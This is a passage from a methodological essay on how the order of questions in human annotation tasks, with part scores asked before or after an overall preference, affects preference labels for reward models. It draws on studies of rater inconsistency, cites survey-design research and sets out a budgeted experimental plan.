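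A simple model shows how inconsistency affects the experiment. Suppose each rater has a settled preference but gives the opposite answer a fraction e of the time. Two answers to the same question will agree with probability:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Agreement of 68% corresponds to e = 0.2, meaning that raters choose against their settled preference 20% of the time. If 55% of raters had a settled preference for A, only 53% would choose it (0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.2). An even split would stay at 50%. A five-point shift in settled preferences would therefore appear as a three-point shift in the labels, and the team would need the larger sample to detect it.

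Inconsistency can also look like an order effect if one order makes raters more erratic. Suppose 83% of raters in both groups have a settled preference for A. With e at 0.2, A wins 70% of the choices. If scoring the parts first tires raters and raises e to 0.32, A's share falls to 62%, although nobody has changed their view of the posters. This still counts as contamination because the labels have changed, but the remedy might be shorter sessions instead of a different order. The team needs repeated items in every group to distinguish increased inconsistency from a change in preference. Here, raters' agreement with their own earlier answers would fall from 68% to 56%.

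Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For scores from 0 to 100, they suggest counting answers within 15 points of each other as consistent. They also suggest using 15 to 20 repeats to judge an individual's consistency, which at those rates requires 190 to 400 items per person. A rater with 40 items would have only two or three repeats, but 322 such raters would provide more than 640, enough to estimate the group's agreement to within about 4 percentage points.

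Repeating a comparison with the questions in the same order measures how inconsistent a rater is, but not whether earlier ratings influence later ones. A rater who always scores looks first may choose the prettier poster both times and appear perfectly reliable, even if the looks score swayed the choice. Ghafouri and colleagues test "order consistency", but they reverse the order of the two responses rather than the order of the questions.

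### How inconsistent raters were in two AI datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were. Both used scales of about 100 points.

PRISM reports 44 cases in which the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to an evasive answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. PRISM classifies 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, where the person probably had no real preference, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. It attributes four to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled view.

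These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The wider figures for PRISM don't establish how often they happen either. The main analysis reports inconsistency in 19.9% of 683 pairs of similar items, while a robustness check with the same similarity threshold reports 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. Many of the differences in score may also be justified. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the main analysis involved the same prompt and the same response, and people can reasonably give different scores to different responses.

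PluriHarms contained no exact repeats, so the researchers compared seven pairs of similar requests. They judged three of these pairs to be equivalent in meaning, and 16.7% of the ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. Two of the three illustrate the difference between a systematic shift and ordinary inconsistency:

| Pair of requests | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording |
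|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app for security research | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |

Individuals were about equally inconsistent on the security requests and the reactor requests. For the security requests, their changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. For the reactor requests, one wording drew ratings 15 points higher on average, and collecting more ratings would not remove that gap. An order effect that matters for training should shift the average in the same way. However, the two reactor requests may not be fully equivalent, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdowns.

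In the paper, removing the more inconsistent raters changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers measured inconsistency by grouping prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of that person's ratings. Raters with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than those above the median, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

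Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive. But someone who rates nearly every prompt about self-harm close to 100 will have a high average and little variation, while someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones will vary more. Removing the second person would make the labels harsher without making them more reliable. The 18.6% is also hard to trace. In simulations with five raters per prompt, the majority label changed for 17 prompts when the researchers used only the more consistent raters and for 11 when they used only the less consistent ones, but the researchers don't explain how these counts lead to the percentage. The finding is a good reason to include exact repeats in a labelling project, but it doesn't give much support for discarding inconsistent raters, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether doing so would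 improve a reward model.

The team couldn't easily screen out inconsistent people in advance either, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

### What a team can recover from existing data

If a project's raters always scored the parts before making an overall choice, its data contain no overall choices made without earlier ratings to use for comparison. As with HelpSteer2-Preference, a high correlation between part and overall scores can't show whether one influenced the other. A low correlation doesn't rule out influence either, because raters would produce one if they left what they had already scored out of their overall judgment. The correlations in the dating experiments were informative only because some students had answered the general question first.

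Whole-first data are a little more useful. Each rater made a first overall judgement before seeing any part question, so the team can compare those first choices with later ones, provided that the guidelines didn't list the criteria and the pairs appeared in random order. But 322 raters give only 322 such choices, so the margin of error is more than 5 points. Later choices may also differ because of practice or fatigue.

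Timestamps can help if the form changed during the project. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for sudden changes in labels around events such as new guidelines, while accounting for changes in the prompts and the models. If a team once moved the overall question, it could compare the labels from before and after the move. The comparison is more convincing if another group of raters kept the old form, since anything else that changed at the same time should have affected that group too. If the project kept rater identifiers, the team can also check for drift within a session and estimate the within-rater correlation needed to plan a proper experiment.

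The most reliable option is to relabel a random sample of the old pairs, randomly assigning new raters to judge them either overall-only or parts-first. Comparing new overall-only labels with the old parts-first ones would be cheaper, but any difference might come from the change of raters. To detect a five-point shift with 40 labels per rater, the team would need about 116 raters in each group. If the team finds a shift, it can use the estimated changes in weights to adjust the rest of the dataset, as long as the old raters and pairs were similar to those in the sample.

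## How to order an annotation task

A team that wants both part scores and an overall judgement can collect them in at least seven ways. The table compares these designs for the poster task with two sub-dimensions. Its illustrative timings assume that a rater needs 40 seconds to read the brief and study two posters, 10 seconds to choose one, and 15 seconds to score both on one sub-dimension. An overall choice alone would take 50 seconds.

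| Design | Main protection | Main weakness | Rater time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall question first | Raters choose before they score that pair | The choice can bias the part scores | 80 seconds |
| Different raters for parts and whole | No one's part scores can sway their own choice | No one's part scores explain their own choice | 120 seconds |
| Same raters, separate sessions | Days pass between the choice and the scores | Raters remember the criteria, and some don't return | 120 seconds |
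| One quality at a time across many outputs | Scores for different qualities are far apart | Raters must study every pair several times | 160 seconds |
| Random order, recorded with each label | The team can measure the effect of order | The effect stays in the data | 80 seconds |
| Page breaks or explicit wording | Raters know whether to sum up or set aside earlier answers | A page break can change the direction of the effect | 80 seconds |
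| Overall score from a formula | There is no overall choice to influence | The formula may not match what people prefer | 70 seconds |

### Asking for the overall choice first

In the whole-first design, the form should lock the rater's choice before the part questions appear. Whole-first takes no longer than parts-first. The essay-scoring result supports the whole-first order, although that study compared average scores rather than choices.

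A rater who discovers the missing address while scoring fit may want to change the locked choice. The form can offer an optional second choice at the end and store both, which records the rater's preference before the part questions and after checking the brief.

Asking for the overall choice first protects the part scores less well than it protects the choice. Someone who has just picked poster A has a reason to score it generously, and in the wine tastings people described identical wines less consistently after rating how much they liked them. Raters may also make the overall choice with the coming part questions in mind. The team could ask the part questions after only a random fifth of the pairs, which would cut the average time to 56 seconds. This would probably reduce the anticipation but not eliminate it, because raters would still know that the questions might come.

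### Keeping the parts and the whole apart

Using different raters for the overall choice and the part scores protects the overall choice best, but the team has to pay two people to study each pair. The team also can't compare a person's scores with that same person's choice. If one rater chooses poster A and another gives it a low score for fit, the team can't tell whether the first rater missed the fault or saw it and chose A anyway. Halo can still affect the part scores, because the second rater scores both looks and fit.

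Raters can make all their choices first, then return on another day to score the parts, which keeps each rater's choices linked to their scores. This works only once, because raters carry the scoring criteria into any later round of choices. People also change their minds. The ChatGPT users who repeated comparisons after three days preferred the same answer only 68% of the time, so researchers may be using later scores to explain a preference that the rater no longer holds.

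Rating one quality at a time across many outputs is meant to reduce halo effects between the qualities, but annotators have to go through the same material repeatedly. In *THERADIA WoZ* (2024), a collection of recordings for emotion research, six French students rated each sequence on five dimensions, such as pleasantness, and watched it once for each dimension. After every viewing, they saw a graph of their ratings and could accept it or start again.

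Separate tasks don't improve every rating. When Novikova and colleagues gave each question its own task, workers agreed more about overall quality, but on the six-point scale their agreement about informativeness fell from 0.93 to 0.78. Separation also doesn't reliably remove the halo effect. The link between beauty and apparent ease of use stayed strong even when students rated all the cash machine layouts on one quality before starting the other.

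### Varying the order and recording it

For AI annotators, Camuffo and colleagues recommend either randomising the order of the criteria across repeated runs or including each criterion's position as a variable in the analysis. A team using human raters should do both, because randomising spreads an order effect across the data without removing it.

The team should assign each rater one order at random and keep it for every pair. This avoids carry-over from one order to the other, and raters are less likely to make mistakes on a form that stays the same.

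Five sub-dimensions have 120 possible orders. A simple rotation needs only five and puts each sub-dimension in every position once, but it keeps most adjacent pairs together. If "looks" comes just before "fit" in the starting order, it does so in four of the five rotations. Drawing a random order for each rater avoids this.

### Page breaks and the wording of the overall question

Two web surveys suggest that order matters less when people can see both questions at once. Jones (2024), in *How does question order impact survey responses?*, describes an experiment by the polling company YouGov with 2,000 American adults. When the questions appeared on separate screens, people rated their own party about half a point lower on a seven-point scale if they had rated the opposing party first. When both questions shared a screen, order had no significant effect.

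*A comparison of question order effects on item-by-item and grid formats* reports a similar pattern in Hungary. People were more doubtful that welfare benefits prevent poverty after a question about whether benefits make people lazy, but only when each question had its own page. Putting another question between the two did not remove the effect. However, the main analysis compared every group with a single same-page group, so its significant differences combine the effects of layout and order. The shift was larger among more conscientious respondents, which suggests that hiring careful raters may not solve the problem.

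Neither survey asked about a part and then the whole. A shared screen can also change answers in other ways. In the hate speech experiment, putting both labels on one screen lowered the rate of offensive language labels by about 7 points. In the dating experiments, answers to the two questions agreed closely when a page break separated them and much less when a joint introduction connected them. Moving a page break could turn assimilation into contrast, so a team should test the layout before relying on it.

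Telling raters what "overall" covers is more direct. Raters can be asked for a summary judgment with "Taking everything into account, including looks and fit, which poster is better?" The wording "Apart from looks and fit, which poster is better?" would limit them to the remaining qualities, which is rarely useful for training a reward model. Schwarz and colleagues expect people to sum up anyway after several specific questions, so the wording should matter most after only one or two.

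### Calculating the overall score

A formula replaces the overall question. With the earlier weights of 0.3 for looks and 0.7 for fit, poster B scores 4.70 and poster A scores 4.60. If the client later decides that looks matter more, the team can change the weights without collecting new labels.

The formula still depends on part scores that halo may have distorted. If A's lettering leads raters to give it 4.5 for fit instead of 4, its total rises to 4.95 and it beats B. In a weighted sum, a high score for beauty can also offset a missing address, even if the client would reject any poster without one. Some faults therefore need a separate rule that disqualifies the output. Whoever wrote the policy can set the weights. To predict what people prefer, the team can instead estimate the weights from the choices of a group that makes only overall judgments.

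### Matching the design to the purpose

For labels that record what users want, most raters should give only an overall judgement, and other people should score the parts. The question should be open, such as "Which poster would you rather use?", and the guidelines should not rank the criteria. Coyne considers agreement between raters a poor check on this kind of label, so the team should record the share of raters who chose each poster, not only the winner.

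When labels apply a written policy, scoring the parts before making the final choice is easier to defend, because the developers want raters to use their criteria. Coyne's example of a suitable question is "Which best fits company policy?" The policy writers can label a few hundred pairs, and the team can then see which order brings raters closer to those labels. If the policy writers can also say how much each criterion counts, combining the scores with a formula may work better than asking raters for a final choice.

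When labels are meant to diagnose faults, the part scores matter most, and asking for an overall choice first can distort them. Raters should answer the part questions without giving an overall judgement, and ideally a different rater should score each quality. Eckman and colleagues recommend asking about each label separately, because people given a list to tick often stop after one or two reasonable options. A fault checklist for posters should therefore ask "Is the address missing?" and "Is any text illegible?" as two yes-or-no questions. Some people tend to answer yes whatever the question, so the list should include a few faults that the posters clearly don't have.

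An annotation project with several purposes can use more than one design. For example, annotators might judge fit against the client's brief, while passers-by judge appeal.

### What survey methodologists recommend

Eckman and colleagues divide answering a question into four steps: understanding it, recalling relevant information, combining that information into a judgement, and fitting the judgement to the available options. Part questions can interfere with the first two steps by changing what annotators take "overall" to mean and by bringing some features to mind before others.

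Their advice on wording is meant to help annotators with the step of understanding the question. An American eighth-grader, aged about 13, should be able to read the questions. Definitions should be in the question itself, because survey respondents often skip instructions and don't open links. If "fit" means "includes everything the brief asks for", the form should use the longer phrase.

They also recommend cognitive interviews, in which a few people explain how they understand each question, followed by a small trial run. For staged annotation, the interviewer can ask raters who have just scored the parts what they included in "overall". Their answers may reveal that some left out appearance because they had already scored it. The answers won't show whether the earlier scores influenced the raters' choices, since people often misjudge what influenced them, as the students who watched the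 Belgian instructor did.

Eckman and colleagues suggest recording how long raters spend on each screen during the main project, adding some items with known answers, and prompting raters who work too fast. In surveys, such prompts slowed people down without making them quit. If raters suddenly spend less time on the final choice, they may have begun to copy their part scores into it.

The advice to shuffle the items conflicts with active learning, in which software selects the items that would improve the model most. A team that uses active learning could still show randomly ordered items to the raters in its order experiment.

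### A plan for 50,000 comparisons

Suppose a company can pay for 50,000 comparisons of generated posters. It wants to train a reward model on clients' preferences, and also wants scores for looks and fit to help it find faults. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical six-week contract in which data arrive in weekly batches, the first weeks are for calibration, and teams expect to discard more of the early data than the later data. The company can therefore test the order of the questions in the first batch and still change the form before collecting most of its labels.

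The company randomly assigns 450 raters to three groups, splitting each labelling supplier's staff among all of them.

| Group | Raters | Labels each | Total labels | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-first, the main order | 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 80% |
| Overall-only | 125 | 40 | 5,000 | 10% |
| Parts-first, the reverse order | 125 | 40 | 5,000 | 10% |

The first batch contains 40 labels from every rater, or 18,000 in all. Each rater sees 38 different pairs and repeats two of them, with at least 20 other items between the first showing and the repeat. The whole-first raters later repeat eight more pairs each, which brings the total number of repeats to 2,500, or 5% of the budget.

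All the first-batch pairs come from one set of 950. In each pair, one poster is prettier and the other fits the brief better. These pairs are used because a change in the weights given to looks and fit can reverse the winner only when the two conflict. To find them, a separate panel scores posters in advance, with some members judging looks and others judging fit. If 30% of pairs qualify, the panel must score about 3,170 pairs, which takes about 97 hours on the timings above, compared with about 1,070 hours for the 50,000 comparisons.

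The main result is the difference between the whole-first and overall-only groups in how often they choose the prettier poster. If labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, its margin of error is about 3 points. The company sets its rule before the first label arrives:

| Difference, in either direction | Decision |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 points | Keep the whole-first form |
| 2 to 5 points | Keep the form for one more batch and move 5,000 labels to new overall-only raters, which reduces the margin to 2.5 points |
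| 5 points or more | Redesign the task |

In a redesign, one group of raters would only choose between posters, and another would only score the parts. The remaining 32,000 whole-first comparisons would have taken about 710 hours. In the same time, the two groups could make 32,000 overall choices and score the parts for about 13,700 of those pairs. That many part scores may be enough, since the company needs a preference for every training pair but can look for common faults in a sample.

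If these pairs make up 30% of the dataset and the rest don't change, a 5-point shift in them would mean a 1.5-point shift across the whole dataset.

Comparing the overall choices of the parts-first and whole-first groups measures the effect of order. The parts-first group scores the parts before making any overall choice, so its scores also serve as a baseline. If scores for looks and fit are clearly more correlated in the whole-first group, the overall choice is probably influencing them, and the company should collect its fault data from other raters.

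The repeated items test whether the longer form makes raters less consistent. With 250 repeats in the overall-only group and 400 from the whole-first group's first batch, the margin of error on the difference in self-agreement is about 7 points. If whole-first raters agree with their own earlier choices 10 points less often, the company should try shorter sessions before concluding that the order is the cause.

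The company keeps 200 of the 950 pairs out of training and tests the reward model on their overall-only labels, because whole-first labels could share the reward model's bias and hide it. After the company also sets aside the repeats and the parts-first labels, 40,150 labels remain for training. It can add the parts-first labels later if its statistical model includes a term for order.

Several of these choices have little direct evidence behind them:

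| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Whole-first as the main order | Indirect evidence from essay scores; nobody has tested it on preferences between AI outputs |
| An overall-only group | Logic: without one, the company can't measure contamination |
| 125 raters in each smaller group | Calculation for a 5-point shift, using an assumed correlation between labels |
| One order per rater | Evidence that earlier questions affect later answers; the size of the carry-over is unknown |
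| Parts-first labels at 10% | Judgement: enough to detect a 5-point difference from the overall-only group |
| Repeats at 5% | Judgement: Ghafouri and colleagues think that even a small set of repeated items can help, but call the minimum useful amount an open question |
| Redesign at 5 points | Judgement about how much bias the company will accept |
| Decision after the first batch | Judgement, based on how suppliers usually deliver data |

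A company with a tenth of the budget could not use these percentages, because with groups of 500 labels it could reliably detect only shifts of at least about 15 points. The company would do better to ask most raters only for an overall choice and pay a few others to score the parts.

### What a dataset paper should report about order

Readers can't judge an order effect if a paper leaves out the questions raters were asked. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites a finding that a quarter of text-generation papers from the previous twenty years did not name the qualities their raters judged, and that fewer than half defined them. Eckman and colleagues ask dataset authors to release the task wording, the instructions (including examples and test questions), and information about the raters. They note that polling firms that disclose their methods through the Transparency Initiative have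 outperformed other firms, though disclosure may not be the cause, since careful firms may be more willing to join.

A paper on a staged annotation project should report:

- every question and answer option in the order raters saw them, with screenshots that show the page breaks
- what raters had read about the criteria before their first item
- whether raters could see later questions, go back, or change an answer, and whether the form rejected inconsistent answers
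- which questions appeared only after particular answers
- whether the question order varied, how the team assigned it, and how many raters and labels each order had
- the results from an overall-only group, or a statement that there wasn't one
- how often raters agreed with themselves on repeated items, separately for each order
- the date of every change to the form or guidelines, and which labels came before it

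The dataset should record, for each label, the question order, the version of the form, the item's place in the session, the side of the screen on which each output appeared, and any revised choice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that public preference data often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters. A random code for each rater is enough to calculate how similar one person's labels are, without using names. Detailed records of screen times or mouse movements raise more serious privacy concerns, so a team may prefer to publish summaries.
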